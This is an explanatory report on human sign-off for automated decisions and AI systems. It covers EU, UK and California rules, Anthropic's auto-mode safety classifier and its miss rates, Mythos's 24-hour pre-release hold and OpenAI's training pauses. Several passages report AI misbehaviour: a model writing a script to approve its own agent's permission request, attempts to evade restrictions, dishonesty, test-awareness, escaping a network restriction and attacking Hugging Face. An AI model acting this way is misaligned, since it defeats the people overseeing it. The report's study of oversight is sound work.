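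The 44 percent looks like evidence that the investigators were rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show that. The agency reviewed only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so anyone whom an investigator had cleared is missing from the figures. Suppose the computer sent investigators 1,000 cases, of which 850 were false accusations, the same share as in the cases it decided alone. If the investigators cleared 86 percent of the false accusations and none of the real fraud, 119 false and 150 true findings would remain:

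share of findings that are false = 119 / (119 + 150) ≈ 44%

The investigators could have been quite good at their job and still left findings that were nearly half wrong, because the computer sent them so many bad cases. But if only 44 percent of the cases sent to them were false accusations, they could have approved every case and produced the same figure. Determining which happened would require measuring how many of the false accusations they caught.

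In January 2017, Michigan's governor signed a law against finding unemployment fraud without human verification, according to the Associated Press (2017). In the same week, a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money on the disputed findings until staff had individually reviewed and confirmed each one and sent the person a new notice. The notice requirement addressed a weakness of requiring only human review, which is that staff could confirm the old decision without telling the person.

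### Five rules compared

The table compares rules from the EU, Britain and California. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, with general rules for high-risk systems and a separate, stricter rule for some biometric identification. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions about individuals. Britain replaced its version of that article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers.

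| Rule | Who must review | Competence and power | Is the decision held? | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in general | People assigned by the organisation using the system | Competence, training, authority and support; able to override or stop the system | Not as a general rule | None set |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | At least two people | Competence, training and authority | Yes, until both confirm the match, with exceptions | None set |
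| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone acting for the organisation | Authority and competence to change the decision, according to EU guidelines | Yes, if the person's involvement is what keeps the decision outside Article 22; otherwise review comes afterwards, on request | None set |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone acting for the organisation | Involvement must be "meaningful" | As under the GDPR | None set |
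| California SB 1120 | A licensed doctor or other licensed health professional | Competent in the clinical issues of the case | Yes, a refusal on medical grounds has to wait | Maximum only |

### The AI Act's overseers

The AI Act's rules on human oversight don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by product safety law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the first group includes AI used in employment, policing and access to essential services, and the second includes AI in medical devices. A European version of MIDAS would probably fall in the first group.

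Most of the requirements in the European Commission's *Article 14* concern the system's design. The supplier must make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

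An overseer with all these powers doesn't necessarily have to approve each decision. If a bank used a high-risk system to score loan applications, an employee who monitored the results and could switch it off might satisfy Article 14, even if the system's rejections took effect immediately. In most cases the article requires a person who can intervene, and any requirement for a sign-off comes from other laws or the organisation itself.

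Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. An overseer can learn about the bias in an afternoon's training and still accept a wrong answer at the end of a long shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised the bias. Companies also used to have a general duty to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but under the recent amendments they only have to take measures to support its development.

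For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, the Act does impose a hold. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests that each should look at the images alone, but Article 14 doesn't say whether the second person may know what the first decided. If they may, the second check could easily be primed, as nearly always happened at the children's hospital in Sydney. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the two-person rule where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

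Article 26 also includes a form of provisional release. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect need permission from a judge or another authority whose decisions are binding. They can ask beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need permission to make a first identification of a possible suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

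### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that another law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. A human can therefore review the decision before it is made, much like a sign-off, or afterwards on request, much like an appeal.

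This gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer as cheaply as possible. If a person takes part before the decision, Article 22 and its right to ask for human intervention no longer apply. But the Information Commissioner's Office notes in its guidance on the British version of the article, *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, that the organisation must still follow the general data protection principles and have a lawful basis for using the data.

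EU guidelines try to remove the incentive by defining which reviewers count. The guidelines, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. By this standard, a doctor who refuses 50 claims in ten seconds without seeing a record doesn't count as human involvement, so the decisions are solely automated.

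Cases in which the reviewer does look at something are harder. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes many ways a real reviewer can still add little. A fraud score shown in red can make someone look guilty before the reviewer has read anything. A reviewer who gets only the data the algorithm used may be unable to see what is missing, such as the dentist's appointment that explains why a warehouse worker clocked in late. An interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership may start to doubt that judgement when the software has given the applicant nine out of ten, because a number is easier to defend than an impression.

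According to the draft, the less time reviewers have, the less meaningful their involvement will be, but "there is no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. Organisations should instead ask how long reviewers usually have, how many cases they handle a day and whether they must meet a quota. The draft cites research on social media moderators who typically had a few seconds for each post that an algorithm had flagged. The researcher concluded that they were employed partly to suggest human control where there was very little, which is the stand-in role that Crootof and colleagues describe.

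The Dutch authority published its guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). They explain how the authority thinks organisations can meet the legal standard, but they don't add a legal duty.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed revising it in November 2025, but a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the revision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes this with approval in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). After the AI Act amendments took effect, White & Case reported that negotiations on the GDPR were continuing.

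Britain's 2025 Act now allows most solely automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act itself now defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't specify how many minutes a review must take, but it lets the government define the term further through regulations. After the Act became law on 19 June 2025, the ICO put its older guidance under review.

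### California's hold on refusals

SB 1120 comes closest to a sign-off in the sense used for medicines and aircraft. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or other health professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. They must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances, so they have to open the patient's record.

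The law doesn't stop an insurer from letting software approve a claim at once, so the patient waits for a human only when the claim might be refused. This seems a sensible way to limit the burden of review, at least for the patient, because a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave the patient without treatment.

An insurer might try to avoid the rule by describing a refusal as an administrative matter. Medicare and Medicaid automatically block claims with the wrong billing codes, but they don't use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. A mismatch between a diagnosis and a blood test could look like either a billing error or a medical question. In van Terheyden's case, Cigna's letter called the test "not medically necessary", which would make it difficult to argue that the refusal was administrative.

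### Time limits that run the other way

None of the five rules sets a minimum review time, and the time limits that exist are maximums. European police have 48 hours to ask for permission, and when California passed SB 1120, insurers there had up to five business days to decide an ordinary request for treatment and 72 hours for an urgent one. These limits protect people from waiting too long, but they also put pressure on reviewers who have too many cases.

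A minimum review time would have made a difference at Cigna, where one doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Reviewing them one at a time, for a minute each, would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna would have had to hire more doctors or go back to paying many small claims.

A one-minute minimum would work mainly by limiting the number of refusals and making them more expensive. The doctor could still spend the minute without reviewing the case, and a minute would be far too short for a complicated cancer case. An employer might also treat the minimum as the normal time for every case. The Dutch authority's reluctance to choose a number therefore seems right for a general law, though a regulator could set one for a single, repetitive kind of decision.

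It would be simpler to require organisations to report how many cases each reviewer decides and how long they take. Cigna already had this information, and sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these claims. A regulator who asked for these figures would have seen the problem without deciding how many minutes a good review takes.

How often reviewers overrule the system is also useful to know, but it's harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers trust it too much. Charette describes an automated system that rated American veterans' disabilities. Human reviewers overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings, even though it awarded considerably more than a human rater would have.

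### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks rules like these can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and struggle to tell which is which. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

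Suppose a city wants to buy software that predicts which families are committing benefit fraud, and critics show that it is often wrong. If a caseworker makes every final decision, the city can point to that instead of having to defend the software's accuracy. The caseworker then gets 200 cases a day, each with a risk score at the top. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the caseworker becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame, because the supplier can say that the score was only advice and the city can say that the caseworker should have noticed the mistake.

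Green would first make the agency show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can provide it. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could use the algorithm only if that case was approved.

His first criticism fits much of the evidence from hospitals and from experiments with AI advice. The second is harder to establish, because agencies also adopt bad systems without human reviewers to take the blame, and even then aren't always forced to justify them. Charette reports that Michigan's old system required human review of fraud accusations and that its replacement, MIDAS, did not. The state still defended MIDAS for nearly two years, while its penalty income rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million.

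A legal requirement for review also gives regulators and courts something to enforce. The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna were a scandal largely because state laws required a doctor to use medical judgement. If those laws had allowed software to refuse claims, the same speed would merely have been a sign of efficiency. Under the GDPR guidelines, a decision with only a token reviewer counts as solely automated, so Article 22 applies, which is supposed to leave the organisation in a worse legal position.

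But that protection only works if someone finds out. ProPublica learned how Cigna's doctors worked from internal records and former employees, whereas van Terheyden's letter looked as if a doctor had considered his case. Green's demand for evidence in advance is therefore the most useful part of his argument, and people who want to keep human review have just as much reason to support it.

The Dutch draft suggests two checks that could provide some of this evidence. Reviewers can decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output, so that the organisation can compare their decisions with that output. The organisation can also add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm didn't select, so that reviewers can't assume that everyone they review is a suspect. Drapeau's proposal for drug factories, to plant errors and count how many reviewers catch, would work here too.

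A test like this has to include both guilty and innocent people. In the Michigan example, investigators cleared 86 percent of the false accusations, and 44 percent of the remaining findings were false. If they had also cleared half of the real fraud cases, that figure would have been 61 percent, even though they caught the same number of false accusations. The organisation would also have to run the test at the workload it plans to impose, since a caseworker who does well with 20 cases a day may do badly with 200.

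## Where do AI agents and new AI models now wait for human approval?

The laws in the previous section mostly concern decisions about people. Companies have also set their own holds for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, such as by running commands or sending messages. A hold can apply to a single action, a finished piece of work, or a new model before employees or customers use it.

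### Blocked, allowed or sent to a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes one way to hold individual actions for approval. Software checks each action an agent proposes against a deny list and an allow list. It blocks actions on the first, runs those on the second immediately, and leaves the rest for a person to decide. Which actions go on each list depends on whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. An agent might be free to read a file, for example, but need permission to delete one from a shared server.

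Their paper catalogues designs without measuring how well this one works, but it explains why the lists are hard to set. A person asked to approve too many actions starts approving by reflex, while an agent that rarely has to ask can cause irreversible damage.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and describes a replacement called auto mode. In this mode, the agent can read and search files without asking. It can also edit project files, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions) lets the user inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block them.

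The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and errs towards blocking. The second checks flagged actions more carefully and allows some of them. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
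|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts needless interruptions from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 actions, but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because the intended users would otherwise probably turn the checks off. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Those cases came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the sample excludes anything nobody noticed.

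The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent's arguments couldn't influence the decision, much as a hospital might stop the first nurse from telling the second one the answer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

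When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. Each of these actions still has to pass a check before it runs, but in most cases a human no longer signs off on it.

### How closely people read the prompts

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them, so they evidently object to some things. But people may reject a sensible plan because they prefer another, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

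Anthropic also measured attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published figures give this breakdown:

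| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Like pairs of nurses, the two tended to miss the same errors. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed.

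The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

These results are a strong argument against relying on people to read a long stream of mostly harmless requests. They are less useful for judging how well a person could review three risky requests a day with enough time to read them, because nobody in the study worked that way. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result.

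Anthropic's evidence from real use points in the same direction but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases. It missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

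A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests, so auto mode adds a check for those users. For someone who used to read every request carefully, auto mode may be a worse check than manual approval.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the next week, and that it would notify administrators of larger organisations before changing theirs. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, which a business and its customers depend on.

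An approval request also gives no protection if the agent can approve it itself. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Its system card describes an earlier version of the model that started a second agent and wrote a script to approve that agent's permission request. The hold needs to be as hard to bypass as the coil of cable that IEX uses to delay orders.

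### Code that fewer people read

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. This review gives people another chance to catch an agent's mistakes. Auto mode partly relies on it when letting the agent edit project files, since someone can look at the edits later.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of them were labeled as AI-written.

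Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests. The volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

Because the volume grew, the percentages show only part of the change. The table converts them into numbers for every 100 pull requests that the company's developers submitted before the increase.

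| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code and commented on more of it. But they also approved roughly three times as many changes without commenting, and about nine times as many changes had no human review. AI reviewers did much of the reviewing that people didn't, and by the end they were checking 84 percent of pull requests, up from about 19 percent.

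The usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The share the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code than a new feature.

The lost human reviews may not have been catching many serious faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught them just as well. There may also be faults that nobody has found. Programmers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and reading each other's code is one way they notice. The reversal rate can also stay steady despite a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the checks before merging have become more lenient.

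The number of failures can rise even if their share of all changes stays constant. If programmers always had to reverse 1 percent of changes (an invented figure), tripling the volume would triple the number of faulty changes that reached the shared code. He and his colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower or less visible harm. They don't regard the company as typical, because it had unusually generous AI budgets and much new code.

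Findings differ on whether AI-written code gets through review faster. In a comparison by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite on average, perhaps because people gave the agents narrower and simpler tasks.

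Review is less consistent outside a single company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have large AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did show signs of it.

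That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that a few very productive people who use AI heavily and get little review may account for most of the gap. The least reviewed group were "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. People reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30 percent later. In projects that were active throughout, the later figure was about 40 percent. A company that wants to restore review might therefore do better to focus on the people who submit the most code than on everything an AI wrote.

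### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off

Amazon has restored some human review after failures, though it disputes what caused them and whether the new rules were about AI. In December 2025, a fault interrupted one of its cloud services in one region. GeekWire cites a Financial Times report in which an employee said engineers had let an AI agent resolve issues without human intervention. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same mistake could happen with any tool or without one, but it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

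In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed several times in a week. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and a later version without that reference.

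NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a wider rule. For 90 days, engineers had to get two people to review any change to about 335 critical systems, and had to document the change before deploying it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Both accounts could be accurate, because this rule covered everyone who changed a critical system, not specifically engineers who used AI. It may also be the better rule, since faulty code can keep customers from checking out no matter who or what wrote it.

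A second reviewer might not have prevented two of the March incidents. NDTV reports that an outage on 5 March, which led to 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change that somebody deployed without formal approval. Adding a reviewer wouldn't have helped unless software also blocked unapproved changes. Similarly, nobody created the record that would have sent Boeing's inspectors to the door plug. In the incident that did involve an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who checked the advice against the same wiki might have approved it.

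### One day's hold on a new model

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including as an agent with access to the company's systems. For Mythos, Anthropic added a 24-hour hold. Only a small group could use the model while specialists in security and AI behaviour ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the hold.

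The specialists found no evidence that the model had consistent goals of its own that conflicted with its developers' aims, and recommended going ahead. But Anthropic later acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour it saw in Mythos emerged only after those 24 hours, when employees used the model under monitoring.

Anthropic gives several reasons. Some of the worst behaviour was rare, and some arose in long tasks that the automated tests couldn't imitate well. A small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of work a whole company does. The short window also encouraged them to focus on the most obvious failures.

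The rarity of bad behavior alone would have made the review difficult, as rarity does for sterility tests. Anthropic's later monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At exactly that rate, testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. The monitoring found clear dishonesty only in earlier versions of the model, in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. At that rate, testers would need about 1.5 million responses for the same chance of seeing a case. A company can run many short tests at once, so extra computers can partly replace extra days, whereas a laboratory has to wait for microbes to grow. Extra computers help less with a task that takes an agent many hours to finish.

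Unlike a vial, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs that Mythos privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the conversations in its main set of behavioural tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even millions of clean results could be misleading.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that checks before release are necessary but can't be the main form of control. They would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing permission repeatedly. Anthropic's experience supports this, since monitoring found what the 24-hour review had missed. However, monitoring usually finds a harmful action after the model has taken it, so it works best while the model can only do repairable damage.

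Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with practice runs on earlier versions and more tests in realistic conditions. The review adds only a day's delay, and even a coarse check could stop a model with an obvious fault.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has delayed training as well as release. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, Axios reported. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success.

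A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September, and OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

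It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The September pause had no fixed length. As at a nuclear hold point, work could not resume until someone consented, but that person worked for a company that lost money while it waited. OpenAI's decisions to pause show that a company can stop itself, but outsiders have little way of knowing how often it considered pausing and decided not to.

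Two proposals from September could make such holds more formal. One, from OpenAI, would require a safety case before frontier training (the training of the most advanced models) continues. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as a drug company does when it seeks marketing authorisation, though much would depend on who judged the argument.

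The other proposal was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to doing this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators who don't depend on the company's sales could provide some of the independence from cost and schedule that American nuclear rules require. But unless the company also agrees to wait for their consent, they can only report a problem and hope someone acts on it.

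### Nine days in July

Companies that let agents act without approval rely on being able to find and correct mistakes afterwards, which can take days. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026).

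OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. By then it could contain the agents and prevent further attacks, but it couldn't stop this one. Even a quick, careful review of the agents' records on 20 July would have come too late, like a PET drug's sterility test that fails after the patients have gone home.

The dates don't show how much of the nine days anyone spent investigating, or whether a person asked to approve the agents' actions would have recognised the danger. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But the attack lasted only three days, so a review that begins a week later can't be the main protection against a similar attack.

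### The case against waiting

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, and a hold delays those too. Nuro, which Anthropic names as a customer, runs research agents overnight so that its engineers find finished pull requests in the morning. If one of those agents needed permission at 1 a.m. and nobody answered until 8 a.m., it would lose seven hours waiting for a decision that might take ten seconds. Reviewing the finished work in the morning avoids that wait, as long as nothing the agent does overnight is irreversible.

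Anthropic also says that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Busier programmers may be more likely to turn the feature on, which would explain some of that difference. Even if auto mode causes all of it, the extra pull requests need reviewers, who were already overloaded at the company that He and colleagues studied.

The main argument against making whole models wait is competition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is that if a careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models. The careful company would also lose income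 and influence that it could have used to make AI safer.

Competition is a stronger objection to long pauses than to short ones. It may be a serious reason not to stop for six months, but it is a weak reason to skip a day of tests. If a company were two months ahead of its nearest rival (an invented figure), a 24-hour review would use up less than 2 percent of that lead, and a two-week pause nearly a quarter.

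Every company in the race can make the same argument. If each refuses to pause because the others might not, none will pause, even if all would prefer to. An agreement or law that bound them all would remove much of the problem, and Amodei's September proposals included coordination between companies on the pace of development. OpenAI paused in August and September without waiting for that, so a leading company can evidently stop for a few weeks despite competition.

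## How long should an AI system's action wait for review?

Anthropic held a new model for 24 hours of tests, but its coding agent can run most commands as soon as a second AI has checked them. A simple calculation can show when such different waits make sense. It compares the harm that another minute of review is likely to prevent with the loss that the delay would cause. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers.

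### The best time to stop looking

Suppose an AI agent wants to change a company's payment software, and a person can examine the change before it takes effect. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is harmful
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- c, the cost of each minute of waiting
- D, the share of harmful actions the reviewer would catch with unlimited time
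- τ (the Greek letter tau), the minutes the reviewer needs to catch about 63 percent of what they would ever catch

After t minutes of examination:

chance of catching a harmful action = D(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here e is about 2.718. If D is 0.8 and τ is 10 minutes, the reviewer catches 51 percent of harmful actions after 10 minutes and 69 percent after 20, but never more than 80 percent. The gains shrink because the reviewer tends to find the easy faults first. The ceiling exists because some faults don't show in the file and the reviewer won't recognise others.

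Airport security provides some evidence for a curve of this shape. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, analysed data from 416 screeners who each looked at 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. A curve with the same gradual rise and ceiling fitted the results well, with an average r² above 0.8 (a perfect fit would be 1). Screeners with special training took an average of 5.7 seconds to identify a bomb correctly, compared with 9.1 for the others. Looking for a bomb in one picture is very different from reviewing a software change, so we can't use this study to estimate D or τ for an AI agent's actions.

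The expected cost of a review combines the harm that gets through with the cost of waiting:

expected cost = pL × [1 − D(1 − e^(−t/τ))] + ct

Another minute of examination reduces the expected harm by about (pLD/τ) × e^(−t/τ) and costs c. The reviewer should stop when the two are equal, which gives the best time, t*:

t* = τ ln(pLD / (cτ))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If pLD is no larger than cτ, even the first minute of waiting loses more than it saves, so the best waiting time is zero.

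Let p be 0.001 (one harmful action in 1,000) and c be $2 a minute, with D and τ as before. For an action that could lose $1,000,000, pLD is $800 and cτ is $20, so the best review time is 10 × ln 40, or about 37 minutes. For an action that could lose $10,000, pLD is $8, which is less than cτ, so the action should go ahead without review. With these numbers, review is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds $25,000.

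The table shows the costs for the million-dollar action.

| Minutes of examination | Harmful actions caught | Expected harm that gets through | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 10 | 51% | $494 | $20 | $514 |
| 20 | 69% | $308 | $40 | $348 |
| 37 | 78% | $220 | $74 | $294 |
| 60 | 80% | $202 | $120 | $322 |
| 120 | 80% | $200 | $240 | $440 |

Any wait between 30 and 45 minutes costs within about $6 of the minimum, so the exact minute hardly matters. Making the possible loss ten times as large lengthens the best wait by only 23 minutes, because by then the reviewer is finding very little. Raising the ceiling from 80 to 90 percent, for example by giving the reviewer better records, would save almost $100 per action, more than any amount of extra reading could.

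Researchers have made this kind of calculation for factory inspection. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives a working speed by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors. But people don't reliably find the best speed by themselves. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people partly adjusted to the costs and probabilities, but often used simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan. Reviewers who are told to take as long as they need may therefore give everything just one quick look.

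### When the reviewer is busy

So far the reviewer has been free whenever an action arrived. Suppose instead that one reviewer handles an average of 10 cases an hour, that cases arrive at random, and that examination times also vary at random around an average of six minutes. Queueing theory then gives a simple formula:

average total delay in hours = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

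| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Average total delay | Part spent in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 1 hour 54 minutes |

Examination takes six minutes in every row. At 9.5 cases an hour, a case sits unexamined for 95 percent of the delay, so most of the wait adds no protection. If 10 or more cases arrive per hour, the queue keeps growing. At 8 cases an hour, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day. If a manager fills most of that time by raising the rate to 9.5, the reviewer has 19 percent more work and the average delay becomes four times as long.

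A queue also changes which actions are worth reviewing. If an action could lose $100,000 and the reviewer is free, the best review length in the model is about 14 minutes, which saves about $32 after the cost of waiting. Waiting costs $2 a minute, so a queue of just over 16 minutes would cancel out the saving.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a similar detection curve but also account for other cases waiting for review. Each minute spent on one case delays all of those behind it, so the reviewer does best to examine only the riskier cases and spend less time on each. In one of their worked examples, review becomes weaker when errors in AI drafts become more common, because the reviewer then opens a draft only if it has at least a 33 percent chance of containing an error, up from 11 percent.

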